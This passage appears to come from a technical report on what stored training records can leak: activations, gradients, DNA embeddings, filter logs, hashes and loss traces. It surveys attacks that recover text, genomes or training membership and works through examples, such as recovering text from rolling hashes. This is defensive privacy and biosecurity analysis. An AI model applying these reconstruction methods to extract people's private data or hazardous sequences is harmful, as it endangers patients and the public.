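| Job | 97% | 89% |
| Social security number | 76% | 38% |
| Home address | 56% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 16% |
| Bitcoin address | 22% | 3% |

According to the paper's introduction, the attack recovered 62% of email addresses from GPT2-XL, but the detailed results list 55% for that model and 62% for Bloom-7B1.

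Questioning the finished models revealed much less. When Dai and colleagues gave each model the rest of a person's record, Bloom-7B1 completed the email address correctly 18% of the time, GPT2-XL did so 4% of the time, and Llama 3 never did. A finished model reveals only what it has memorised, whereas an activation reflects the text the model is processing at that moment.

Many of the attack's failures were near misses, such as a phone number with one wrong digit. An attacker who also has the checkpoint can repair some of these. A nine-digit number with exactly two wrong digits has 2,916 possible corrections, and the attacker can run each one through the model and compare the resulting activation with the stored one, as SipIt does. This works only if the text before the number is correct, because every activation also depends on the preceding tokens.

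The decoder must have the same architecture as the model under attack. When Dai and colleagues attacked GPT2-XL's personal records using a decoder with Mistral's architecture, perplexity rose from about 4 to 117. Anyone with an audit archive would know the right architecture, which an outsider might have to guess. If the model was trained from scratch, the attacker would have no public version to copy, but an archived checkpoint would work just as well.

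### Deep layers and long texts

Deeper layers represent abstract ideas more than particular words. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption that this makes their activations safer to store. One of the attackers in the paper is a safety auditor who has permission to read activations and secretly keeps a copy to decode later.

An attacker who has the model's weights can adjust a set of input vectors until they produce the recorded activations, then look up the token nearest to each vector. The adjustments become very unstable in deep layers. Dong and colleagues solved this by building each input vector from 4,096 fixed directions and adjusting only the proportions. The table shows the results for 479 short instructions on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The token score combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of recovered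 tokens that are correct.

| Layer | Token score | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | 56 | 4% |

Exact recovery is rarer from deeper layers, but more than half of the content is still recoverable from the last layer. Length also offers little protection. The attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 with a token score of 87. Length can defeat the subspace test on gradients, but an archive of activations contains a separate vector for every token.

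Dong and colleagues also tested an attack that didn't require access to the model's weights. They assumed that the attacker could submit texts to the model and see the resulting activations, and they used these pairs to train a translation model that turned activations back into text. It recovered 61% of short instructions word for word when it had been trained on similar ones. It did badly on programming questions after being trained on general conversation, so an attacker without the weights needs to know roughly what kind of data to expect.

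### When gradients expose the activations

Protecting activations may not be enough if the archive also contains gradients. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training* describes a system in which a trusted computer sends activations to an untrusted cloud server and hides the real rows among decoys. The trusted computer then calculates the loss from the real rows only and returns the gradient to the server. Every decoy's gradient was therefore exactly zero, so the server could identify the real rows without error in all nine runs.

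*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* reports that an attack on the transmitted data recovered only about one more token per hundred than always guessing the same token would. But every run in a realistic configuration passed a privacy check of the activations alone and failed the same check when it included the gradients. Limiting the size of each row's gradient and adding noise closed this leak with little harm to the model. A developer who tests each kind of archived record separately could miss a leak in the same way.

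### Why noise is a weak remedy

The obvious defence is to add random noise to an activation before storing it. Dong and colleagues tested this and several other defences on Llama 3, and measured how well the model still answered exam questions. Rounding the weights to four bits barely affected their trained attack. Dropping 70% of the numbers in each activation lowered the exam score almost to the level of guessing, yet the attack still recovered text similar in meaning to the original. Noise in the input vectors stopped the attack only at levels that made the model useless. Their other attack, which uses the model's weights, was much more fragile and recovered nothing meaningful from noisy activations.

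These results might mean only that the noise was badly designed. A developer could put most of the noise in the directions that affect the model's predictions least. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested 1,536 designs for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise across 32 layers of five models.

In Bell's test, an attacker gets one noisy activation and picks, from 50,000 candidate texts, the one whose activation fits it best. A design offers moderate privacy if the attacker picks correctly no more than half the time. It offers moderate usefulness if the model, continuing from the noisy activation, chooses the same next token as it did without the noise at least half the time. None of the 1,536 designs achieved both. None qualified when Bell lowered the usefulness threshold to 20%, and only three did at 10%, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

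Some ways of adding noise to stored activations appear to protect the text only if the attacker doesn't know how the noise was added. Suppose the noise typically shifts the first number in an activation by 10 and the second by 0.1. The true text has the activation (1, 1), another candidate has (9, 2), and the archive contains (8, 1.05). An attacker who picks the candidate closest to the archived activation will choose the wrong text. An attacker who knows the typical shifts will choose the true text, because the noise is very unlikely to have moved the second number from 2 to 1.05.

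| Candidate | Ordinary distance | Squared distance in units of noise |
|---|---|---|
| True text (1, 1) | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong text (9, 2) | 1.4 | 90.3 |

An attacker who uses ordinary distance picks the wrong text, but one who divides each difference by the typical noise in that direction can use the second number to rule that text out. On Mistral-7B, one of Bell's designs cut the first kind of attacker's success rate to 7%, while other designs of similar usefulness left it above 90%. The second kind of attacker succeeded every time against the same design.

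Bell also proved a limit on all designs of this type. Let K be the permitted damage to the model's predictions and d the hidden width. Then for some difference between two activations, the squared distance in units of noise is at least

ρ²d / 2K

where ρ is the size of the difference, measured by its effect on predictions. The reason is that the damage budget has to cover every direction. If the directions are scaled to matter equally, the noise variances can add up to at most 2K, so at least one direction gets no more than 2K/d. With d = 4,096, K = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the result is about 20, which means the two activations are 4.5 standard deviations apart. Wider models make the problem worse. The limit applies to any difference of that size, including ones that no pair of real texts produces, so it does not by itself explain why all 1,536 designs failed.

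One design did protect the activations reliably, by adding noise to each number in inverse proportion to its effect on predictions. At a high noise level, the attacker's success rate was 0.1% or less in all 32 layers, but the noise also made the activations less useful. An attacker with the activations at every position recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly from GPT-2 Small without noise, 23% with equally strong noise in every direction, and none with this design.

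Bell's main experiments use only the last token's activation, from one layer at a time, for texts of 32 or 64 tokens. Storing more positions or layers would give an attacker more evidence. Other kinds of noise remain largely untested.

The measure of usefulness may also be stricter than an audit requires. An auditor needs a probe to give the right answer from a stored activation, but does not need the model to continue from it. A developer could therefore add overwhelming noise in every direction except the one the probe reads. But auditors could then use the archive to answer only the questions the developer had in mind when choosing the noise, and storing the probe's answers would be simpler.

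### A model with separate memory

Bell proposes changing the model instead. A split-memory transformer divides each activation into a narrow trunk, which produces the predictions, and a wide memory branch, which can influence the trunk only weakly. The developer can then add strong noise to the memory branch without harming the predictions much. In Bell's tests, such a model achieved both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy.

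The model was also much worse at predicting text. With about 90 million weights, an ordinary transformer reached a loss of 4.23 (a perplexity of about 69), while the split versions reached 5.80 to 6.08 (330 to 437). In tests with up to a billion weights, the gap grew from 1.18 to 2.15. Bell trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, so longer training might narrow the gap. The design also requires training from scratch, so it can't protect activations from existing models.

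### One position, averages and probe scores

A developer can also store less. The table compares four options for a 512-token text and one layer of a model with a hidden width of 4,096.

| What the archive keeps | Size | What attackers have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all positions | 4 MB | Whole texts, often exactly |
| Activation at one position | 8 KB | Sentence structure and some words |
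| Average over all positions | 8 KB | Untested for decoders; many words from some embedding models |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | Untested |

In their study of tools that describe activations, Li and colleagues also trained models to reconstruct the input from the activations. They measured success with BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts shared words and phrases. Reconstructions from all of Llama 3's activations in one layer scored 95 out of 100, while the best score from the last token's activation alone was 13. One reconstruction from the last token's activation correctly stated that something "was released in the United States" but changed the date from 2 May to 23 September 2003.

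This gap probably reflects the difficulty of the search, since the injectivity theorem applies to a single position and the vector's 8 KB is more than enough to hold the text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient attack on one position to future work, so an archive of last-token activations could become readable later. An attacker with the weights can already test such an archive for a suspected document, as with a gradient store.

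The theorem does not cover averaged activations. Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search, often average over positions, and Dai and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered 50% to 70% of a text's words from such vectors. DNA embeddings raise the same concern. An attacker could also check a suspected document against the average over one text. An average over hundreds of texts should hide more, for the same reason that a summed gradient does.

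Probe scores reveal the most detail. Khatri's software, also called *Undercurrent*, runs probes on a model while it answers users and can stop an answer before the next token. Its logs record the probe's result and the shape and number format of each activation, but not the activation itself. In one demonstration, a probe for toxic language scored an insult 0.991 and a compliment about a recipe 0.025. On 300 test comments, probes in different layers ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 82% to 85% of the time.

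A single score is far too small to contain a text, but it can still be sensitive. If a probe detects mentions of a disease, its score may amount to a diagnosis. Khatri notes that verdicts come from what users wrote, and advises operators to disclose what they monitor and delete it when they no longer need it. How much an attacker could learn from a large collection of scores is an open question.

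How much the scores reveal depends partly on how many are stored. If an activation consists of two numbers, and one probe computes their sum and another their difference, anyone who knows the probes can work out both numbers from the scores. Similarly, 4,096 independent weighted sums would determine an activation of 4,096 numbers exactly, and storing them at every position would make the text recoverable again. A few dozen precise scores per document would not reveal its text this way, but could identify the document to someone who has a copy of it and the model. Storing only whether each score passed a threshold would reveal less.

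Scores also lack the main advantage of activations, because an auditor can't use them to answer a question that nobody thought of during training. To run a new probe, the auditor would have to recompute the activations of selected documents from the data and the checkpoint, as with per-example gradients.

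## DNA embeddings and hazardous training data

Some models learn from DNA instead of text, and their activations can reveal the sequences they process. Leaking patients' DNA threatens their privacy and that of their relatives, while leaking sequences from dangerous viruses could help someone harm people who have no connection to the data.

### Five levels of pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

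| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | Managed access, audit logs, rate limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
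| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Pre-screening, with further checks such as facial recognition |

In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to the data, and only checked results leave. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary. They assume that a model learns more from measurements of what a virus does than from its sequence alone. But they note that several models predict viral fitness from sequences only. If many models can do this, the framework may underrate plain sequences.

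The proposal has no general rule on whether a record inherits the level of the data it was derived from, and it does not discuss gradients or losses. It does place protein structures in BDL-1, whether software predicted them from viral sequences or a laboratory measured them. Under the proposal, trusted research environments should refuse to export the weights of models trained on high-hazard content, which would apply to checkpoints. They should also store embeddings instead of raw sequences where feasible, which makes sense only if embeddings are safer.

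### Reading DNA back from embeddings

In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Ouaari, Kreuer and Pfeifer (2026) tested whether DNA embeddings are private. Here, an embedding is an activation that one institution computes from its DNA data and shares with another instead of the sequence. A passive attacker intercepts the embeddings and can tell which model produced them from the number of entries in each vector. The attacker then runs public human DNA through that model and trains a decoder on the results, much as Dai and colleagues did with text.

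The three models split DNA into units of different lengths. Evo 2, which has 7 billion weights, processes one letter at a time. Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) mostly uses blocks of six letters, and DNABERT-2 uses blocks of varying length.

When the attacker had a separate vector for every token, a small network could recover most of the DNA sequence by translating each vector on its own. In the paper's first version, it recovered more than 98% of the letters in 100-letter sequences. It reconstructed about 99% of the sequences perfectly from NTv2 and about 80% from each of the other models.

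Averaging the vectors over all positions makes the sequence harder to recover, but some information about order survives because a letter's vector also depends on its neighbours. If each letter always had the same vector, the average would reveal only how often each letter occurred, so AACG and GCAA would look identical. To exploit the surviving information, Ouaari and colleagues used a transformer decoder with 21 to 41 million weights, which estimates the sequence's length and then predicts the token at each position.

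The results are scored by Levenshtein similarity, which is 1 minus the error rate. The error rate is the number of single-letter edits needed to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If the original is ACGT and the recovered sequence is ACT, one edit is needed and the score is 0.75. Random guesses score between 0.34 and 0.44. The table shows the similarity for 50,000 unseen sequences of each length, with the share recovered perfectly in brackets.

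| Letters averaged | DNABERT-2 | Evo 2 | NTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 (5.5%) | 0.67 (0.6%) | 0.98 (88.0%) |
| 25 | 0.53 (0.2%) | 1.00 (96.2%) | 0.98 (71.1%) |
| 50 | 0.52 (0.1%) | 0.93 (31.8%) | 0.88 (17.5%) |
| 100 | 0.51 (0.0%) | 0.67 (1.6%) | 0.68 (4.2%) |

Longer sequences are harder to recover from averaged embeddings, except that with Evo 2, ten-letter sequences were harder to recover than 25-letter ones. Ouaari and colleagues attribute this exception to the model's filters, which use several preceding letters as input and receive only zeros in their place at the start of a sequence.

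DNABERT-2 looks much safer than the others. The first version of the paper suggested that its variable blocks were the reason, but according to the revised version, the experiments cannot establish this because the models also differ in size, design and training data. DNABERT-2's resistance also depends on which layer the developer saves. In a smaller test with 25-letter sequences, similarity was 0.50 for the last layer and 0.72 for the third.

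The attack also worked on the DNA of real individuals. Among 338 fragments of 25 letters that contained personal variants and did not appear in the decoder's training data, it recovered 96.4% perfectly from Evo 2 and 73.4% from NTv2. With either model, 16 fragments from places where people's DNA often differs were enough to identify the right person among 1,000 at least 90% of the time, if the attacker knew the fragments' locations in the genome. Without the locations, the attacker needed 64 fragments.

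All these experiments used human DNA and measured privacy, so we can only infer what they mean for pathogen data. The method does not depend on human DNA, which suggests that viral sequences could leak too. But a decoder trained on human DNA might do worse on viral genomes, which have a different composition. Evo 2's developers also left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, which could make its activations for those viruses more or less revealing. Until someone tests this under proper controls, it would be prudent to give per-position embeddings the same BDL as the sequences they came from. An embedding averaged over thousands of letters is probably safer, although Ouaari and colleagues tested no sequence longer than 100 letters.

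### How hazardous data differs from personal data

An attacker must already have a sequence to test whether it was in a training set. If the sequence belongs to a patient, the result can reveal the patient's diagnosis. Testing a published viral genome reveals little, except perhaps which pathogens the developer was studying.

Reconstruction is the greater danger with hazardous data, and average accuracy is a poor guide to it. The attack on Evo 2's averaged embeddings perfectly recovered only 1.6% of 100-letter sequences, but that is about 800 of the 50,000. Many of these may be repetitive stretches, which were easier to recover in the paper's first version. For a hazardous dataset, the risk depends on whether the recovered sequences include any of the few most dangerous ones. A developer should therefore test those separately, because a low overall recovery rate can hide a failure to protect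 them.

The harm also depends on whether the data are available elsewhere. Leaking a genome that anyone can download adds little harm, and Bloomfield and colleagues limit their framework to newly created data.

Personal records usually concern one person, whereas a hazardous fact can appear in many places. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) classify biological information by topic in *BioTIER*, a set of 542 test questions for language models. They recommend excluding only the narrowest and most dangerous set of topics from training data. One such topic could appear in a journal article, a thesis and a forum post, in different words each time. Deleting the article would leave the other two, and a paraphrase may be as useful to an attacker as the original wording.

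### Why differential privacy weakens for groups

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record at a time, and a smaller epsilon (ε) gives a stricter limit. If a fact appears in k records, the limit on their combined effect is k times epsilon:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in k records, and S is any set of possible results. The rule follows from changing one record at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

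| Records containing the fact | Largest factor at ε = 0.1 | Largest factor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

At a factor of 2.7, an attacker who sees the result can learn only a limited amount about whether the records were present. At a factor of 22,026, the guarantee allows the attacker to become almost certain. Both factors are upper limits, so the actual leak may be much smaller, but at 22,026 a developer can't rely on the guarantee to rule out a large leak.

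Groups of records that share features form easily in biological data. If a developer cuts a genome of 30,000 letters into pieces of 1,000, the genome becomes 30 records. If the dataset contains 100 nearly identical genomes of the same virus, their shared features appear in about 3,000 records. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, because the genomes differ slightly.

The developer could apply the differential privacy guarantee to the whole group of records that contain the same fact, but would have to know which records those are, and protecting 100 records as strictly as one takes roughly 100 times as much noise. Even then, differential privacy would be a poor fit. It is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common while hiding what is particular to each, and in hazardous data the dangerous information may be what the records have in common.

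### Records of what a filter removed

Developers who want a model to lack hazardous knowledge can filter its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. A blocklist first picks out documents that contain certain terms. A classifier then scores each of these documents, and the developer excludes those that score above a threshold. The classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

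An auditor checking such a filter needs its log. The removed documents show that the filter ran, and those that scored just below the threshold show what it may have missed. But anyone who sorts the log by score gets a ranked list of the most hazardous documents in the collection. Deleting their text may not help if the log still contains titles or web addresses, because an attacker can use those to find the documents. The log therefore needs about as much protection as the documents. One option is to keep it in a trusted research environment, where the auditor can run tests on it and take away only the results.

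Publishing only the number of removed items is safer, but an auditor has to know the filter and the threshold to interpret that number. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, ran four safety filters over the same 7.94 million training images. The strictest flagged about a million images (12.76%), and the most lenient flagged about 96,000 (1.21%).

Removing everything a filter flags also does not guarantee a safe model. In the same study, a model trained without the images flagged by the most lenient filter still produced unsafe images for about 16% of test prompts, compared with about 20% for a model trained with the usual share of them.

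Counts can also reveal whether the filter flagged a particular document. If a developer reports 41 removed documents, then adds one document to the collection and reports 42, the filter must have flagged the added document. Someone who can add documents and see exact counts could learn what the filter misses. Reporting rounded totals, and only once per training run, would make this harder.

### Hashes and content that attackers can guess

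A developer can store a hash of each removed item instead of the item itself. As with the index of a gradient store, an auditor can then look up known hazards, but an attacker can also look up guesses.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues faced this problem when they designed SecureDNA, which compares orders for synthetic DNA with a database of hazards (*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, 2024). The system has to check sequences as short as 30 letters. A cluster that computes a trillion hashes per second could hash all 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) sequences of that length in about two weeks. Longer sequences are safe from an exhaustive search, but an attacker could still hash every sequence in a public database.

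Baum and colleagues' solution makes the hash depend on a secret key split among several servers. In their example, any three of five servers can together compute a hash without seeing the sequence. The servers also limit how many hashes a user can request, which makes mass guessing impractical. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes an attack that gets around this limit, so the protection depends on the protocol's details. A similar service could let auditors check a filter log while making stolen hashes useless on their own.

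An auditor may not need a list of removed items at all. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a log of the data that a developer did use, which lets a verifier check whether a given sample was included or left out. The auditor can bring a list of hazards and confirm that none of them matches. To make fragments searchable, the log contains a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens:

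H = d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L (mod p)

where d₁ to d_L are the tokens' numbers, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. "Mod p" means keeping the remainder after division by p. This hash is fast to compute because each run shares all but one token with the next, but the overlap also makes it possible to recover the text.

Suppose the tokens are single digits, L is 3, a is 57 and p is 1,009. The text 3, 1, 4, 2 has two runs, whose hashes are 727 and 452. An attacker who multiplies the first hash by 57 and subtracts the result from the second cancels the two shared tokens. This leaves 382, which must equal the fourth token minus 546 times the first (mod p). The 546 is the remainder when 57³ is divided by p. The attacker tries all ten digits as the first token. Only 3 gives a single digit for the fourth token, and that digit is 2.

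With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 19-digit prime, the same calculation would almost always give a single answer after at most 100,000 trials. An attacker who knows a, p and L, and has the hashes in their original order, could read a long text without guessing any of it in advance. This follows from the published formula, and a developer can prevent it by encrypting the hashes or discarding their order. For fast searches, Liu and Sharma also put the hashes into a Bloom filter, a compact table that does not preserve order, though an attacker can still use it to confirm a guess.

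Hashes match only exact copies. An auditor would therefore miss a hazardous document that had been reworded in the training data, or a sequence with a change in every run of L letters, and might wrongly conclude that the developer had excluded it.

Cryptographic proofs could allow broader checks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that every training example satisfied a stated policy. The proof can reveal rough counts without revealing which examples the developer used. In ZkAudit, a system covered in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to a dataset, and auditors can later request the result of a function computed on it. An auditor could use this to run a new hazard classifier over old training data and receive only the number of hits. The developer would have to restrict the permitted functions, because an auditor could also submit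 one that tests for a particular document. Speed is also a problem. Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow to be practical, and cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

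## Loss records and other per-example numbers

Training software already computes the loss, a single number, at every step, so keeping losses takes almost no extra computation or storage. "The losses" can mean any of four records, and how much they reveal depends on how finely the developer records them. The table gives their sizes for a million texts of 512 tokens, assuming ten passes over the data, batches of 1,000 texts and two bytes per loss.

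| Record | One number for each | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Training step | 20 KB |
| Single loss | Text | 2 MB |
| Loss trace | Text and pass | 20 MB |
| Per-token losses | Token, for one pass | 1 GB |

An auditor can compare the average losses with the results of a replay, or use them to choose which steps to check. These averages normally reveal almost nothing about any one text. But Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) found in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that a single average loss can reveal every label in a dataset if the attacker chooses the predictions.

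Suppose an attacker submits 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12 as the probabilities that five patients have a disease, then sees the average loss L. If the second, third and fifth patients are ill, L is 0.747. The attacker multiplies e^(−5L) by the product of the denominators, 6,912, and gets 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. Those are the numerators for the three ill patients, and no other group gives the same product, because the numerators are different primes. A thief who only reads a training log cannot choose the model's predictions, so this attack does not work on an archive.

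### Deciding membership from one loss

A low loss has two possible explanations. The model may have memorised the example, or the example may be so easy that any competent model would get it right. Carlini and colleagues' attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), separates the two with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the model under attack. Half of them train on the suspected example and half do not. The attacker computes a score from each shadow model's loss on the example and fits one bell curve to each half. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, write the final comparison as

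A = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

where s is the score from the model under attack, and N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² at that score. A high ratio suggests that the example was in the training set.

Suppose every curve has a standard deviation of 1 and higher scores mean lower losses. On an ordinary photo of a frog, the shadow models average 6.0 if they trained on it and 5.8 if they did not. A score of 6.0 then gives a ratio of 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership. On an unusual photo, the averages are 6 and 2, and a score of 5 gives a ratio of 55. The evidence of membership is much stronger for the unusual photo, even though its loss is higher.

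LiRA is expensive, because an attacker may need hundreds of shadow models and each costs as much to train as the original.

### Ranking examples by their loss traces

A developer can find the most exposed examples without any shadow models. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) ranks training images by how widely each image's loss varied during training. Its method, LT-IQR, computes the interquartile range of each image's loss trace by sorting the losses and subtracting the value a quarter of the way up the list from the value three quarters of the way up. The table shows three invented traces.

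| Image | Losses over five passes | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unusual, learned late | 2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 0.4, 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Unusual, never fully learned | 3.0, 2.6, 2.3, 1.9, 1.5 | 0.7 |

The first two images end with the same loss, but the model learned the typical one from other images like it and probably had to memorise the unusual one. When Pollock and colleagues compared such groups of real images, LiRA could identify 29% of the unusual images that the model eventually learned, 12% of those whose loss stayed high, and 5% of average images.

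Their main experiment trained an image classifier for 100 passes over 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. They then ran LiRA with 256 shadow models and found 2,435 images that it could identify as members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 250 images with the widest spread in their loss traces, measured by LT-IQR, 92% were in this group. The share was 21% when images were ranked by final loss and 20% when they were ranked by gradient size. Of the top 1,250 images by LT-IQR, 76% were in the group.

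The result held for two other classifiers (79% and 91%) and two other image collections (97% and 94%). Summarizing the trace by its average or its slope made little difference on CIFAR-10 (91% and 89%), but the highest loss alone reached only 42%. Collecting the losses added no measurable time to training, but added about 20% when the software had to process every image again without the random cropping and flipping used in training.

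LT-IQR helps a developer or auditor decide which examples to remove or test more thoroughly. It cannot test membership, since every image it ranks comes from the training set. It also does not show how many examples are at risk, because Pollock and colleagues found no principled way to choose a cut-off. Computing it requires a loss trace, so if a language model trained on a document only once, the developer would have to run that document through several checkpoints to get a trace.

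The paper argues that LT-IQR gives attackers little help, because they normally have no access to records made during training. An audit archive stores those records, so anyone who steals it gains that access. If a hospital's archive files each trace under a patient number, a thief can make the same ranking, see which patients have unusual records that the published model is most likely to expose, and target those records.

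### Rebuilding a trace from outside

*Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who has no traces can make a substitute. In its attack, TrajectoryMIA, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the target's outputs (distillation) and saves a copy after each pass through the data. The losses on these copies for an image suspected of being in the target's training data form the substitute trace. The attacker does the same with one shadow model, whose training data is known, and uses the results to train a classifier that distinguishes members from non-members.

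On the image collection CINIC-10, TrajectoryMIA identified 5.3% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA identified 5.0% but needed 256 shadow models. When TrajectoryMIA used only the artificial trace, without the image's loss on the target model, it identified 1.7%.

A thief with archived checkpoints could compute a suspected image's real trace, which might work better, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. When they trained the classifier on the shadow model's real traces, the rate fell to 2.8%, probably because the target's traces were still artificial and did not match the training traces.

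The target model was also unusually easy to attack. It classified 97.4% of its training images correctly but only 60.7% of new ones, a sign that it had memorised much of the training set. Against a model trained on three times as many images, the attack's success rate fell to 2.8%.

### Weak results on language models

Language models are harder to attack this way. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of GPT-2's design, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to run LiRA at full strength. They trained each model once on a standard amount of web text for its size. A random member outscored a random non-member 69.9% of the time in the most vulnerable model and 55.3% of the time in the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

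The attack was stronger when models trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, the figure was 62.0% after one pass over the data and 74.4% after two passes over half as much data. For another model, it was 79.7% after ten passes. Longer texts and texts used late in training also tended to be more exposed. However, many verdicts on individual texts were unstable and could change if the model trained on the same data in a different order.

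Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They tested whether the model, given the first 50 tokens of each text, would reproduce the next 50. For the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of an exact match. An auditor with only the finished model will therefore rarely be able to prove that it trained on a particular document, and a positive result would not mean that the model can reproduce the document.

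The paper presents these results as an upper limit for weaker attacks, but its version of LiRA uses only each text's overall loss. If memorising a patient's name lowers the loss on one token from 9 to 1, the average over 512 tokens falls by only 0.016. Rossi and colleagues adapted LiRA to use the loss on every token and account for correlations between those losses. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this detected up to 87.5 times as much memorisation as using the overall loss. They fine-tuned one language model and trained another of an older design, so the gain could be smaller for large models trained from scratch. The result suggests that per-token losses are more sensitive than averages, even if nobody can turn them back into text.

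### From membership to reconstruction

An attacker with a good enough membership test and a list of every possible record could reconstruct the training set by testing each record in turn. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) derives how low the test's false-positive rate must be. For a training set of n records and a small permitted chance of failure δ, the paper's attacker tests n²/δ candidates and needs a rate of the order of δ²/n².

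With 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, the attacker tests 100 million candidates and needs a false-positive rate of about one in 10 billion. The expected number of false matches is then 0.01, so every record the test flags is probably genuine. If the test recognises 30% of the training records, the attacker recovers about 300. At the 0.1% false-positive rate that researchers usually report, the same search would produce about 100,000 false matches and at most 1,000 genuine ones.

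The theorem applies to any learning algorithm, but it assumes a powerful attacker who designs the data distribution, knows its parameters, and can tailor it to the algorithm. Every training record also comes from the attacker's own list. For data with too many possibilities to list, Levi and Dagan give a faster method that tests one candidate from each of a manageable number of categories. They use it to prove that any learner that accurately estimates an average (a simple convex problem) on all distributions must reveal a constant fraction of its training data on some of them.

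None of this shows that an attacker can reconstruct a language model's training data from its losses. The theorem matters most when the attacker has a complete list of possibilities, as with the standard hospital letter and its 500,000 possible combinations of name and diagnosis. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 500 wrong versions of the letter, so the attacker would need a test with a much lower rate.

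### What ten losses can hold

A loss trace can provide that precision. Ten losses of 16 bits each hold 160 bits, while a text of 512 tokens takes roughly 1,500 to 8,700 bits, as calculated for gradient stores. An enormous number of plausible texts must therefore share the same trace, so nobody can reconstruct an arbitrary page from it.

Identifying one letter among 500,000 versions takes only 19 bits. An attacker with the checkpoints can compute the losses of every version and look for the one that matches the archived trace. A single 16-bit loss has at most 65,536 possible values, so several versions would share it. Ten losses could be enough to identify the letter, although they hold less than 160 bits of information because a text's loss usually changes little between consecutive checkpoints.

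As with a gradient store, a thief or an auditor could use the same lookup to check for a known document. The lookup needs only a matching entry in the archive. It doesn't depend on the model treating training texts differently from other texts, so it avoids the problem that Hayes and colleagues ran into. The match would be less reliable if the developer logged the losses between checkpoints, because the attacker would then have to rebuild the weights for those steps. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic, and no one has measured how well the lookup works on a real loss archive.

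### Reading text from per-token losses

Researchers have good reasons to record the loss for each token. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) shows that a smooth average curve can hide sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens. Its public data include the loss histories of a million tokens. An auditor could use such histories to find out when a model learned a hazardous fact.

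The loss on a token depends on the text before it. In one sample that *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) prints, the same token has a loss of 4.68 at one position and 0.0075 at another. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Reversing the sign of the log-probability formula in *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) gives

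loss = ln(Σ e^(z_v)) − z_x

where z_x is the correct token's logit and the sum runs over the logits z_v of the whole vocabulary. An attacker who has the checkpoint and knows the text so far can run the model once, compute the loss that every possible next token would have had, and compare these with the logged value.

Take the earlier model with a vocabulary of four tokens. The attacker knows that the text starts with "Anna", and the archive contains losses of 0.22 and 1.05 for the next two tokens.

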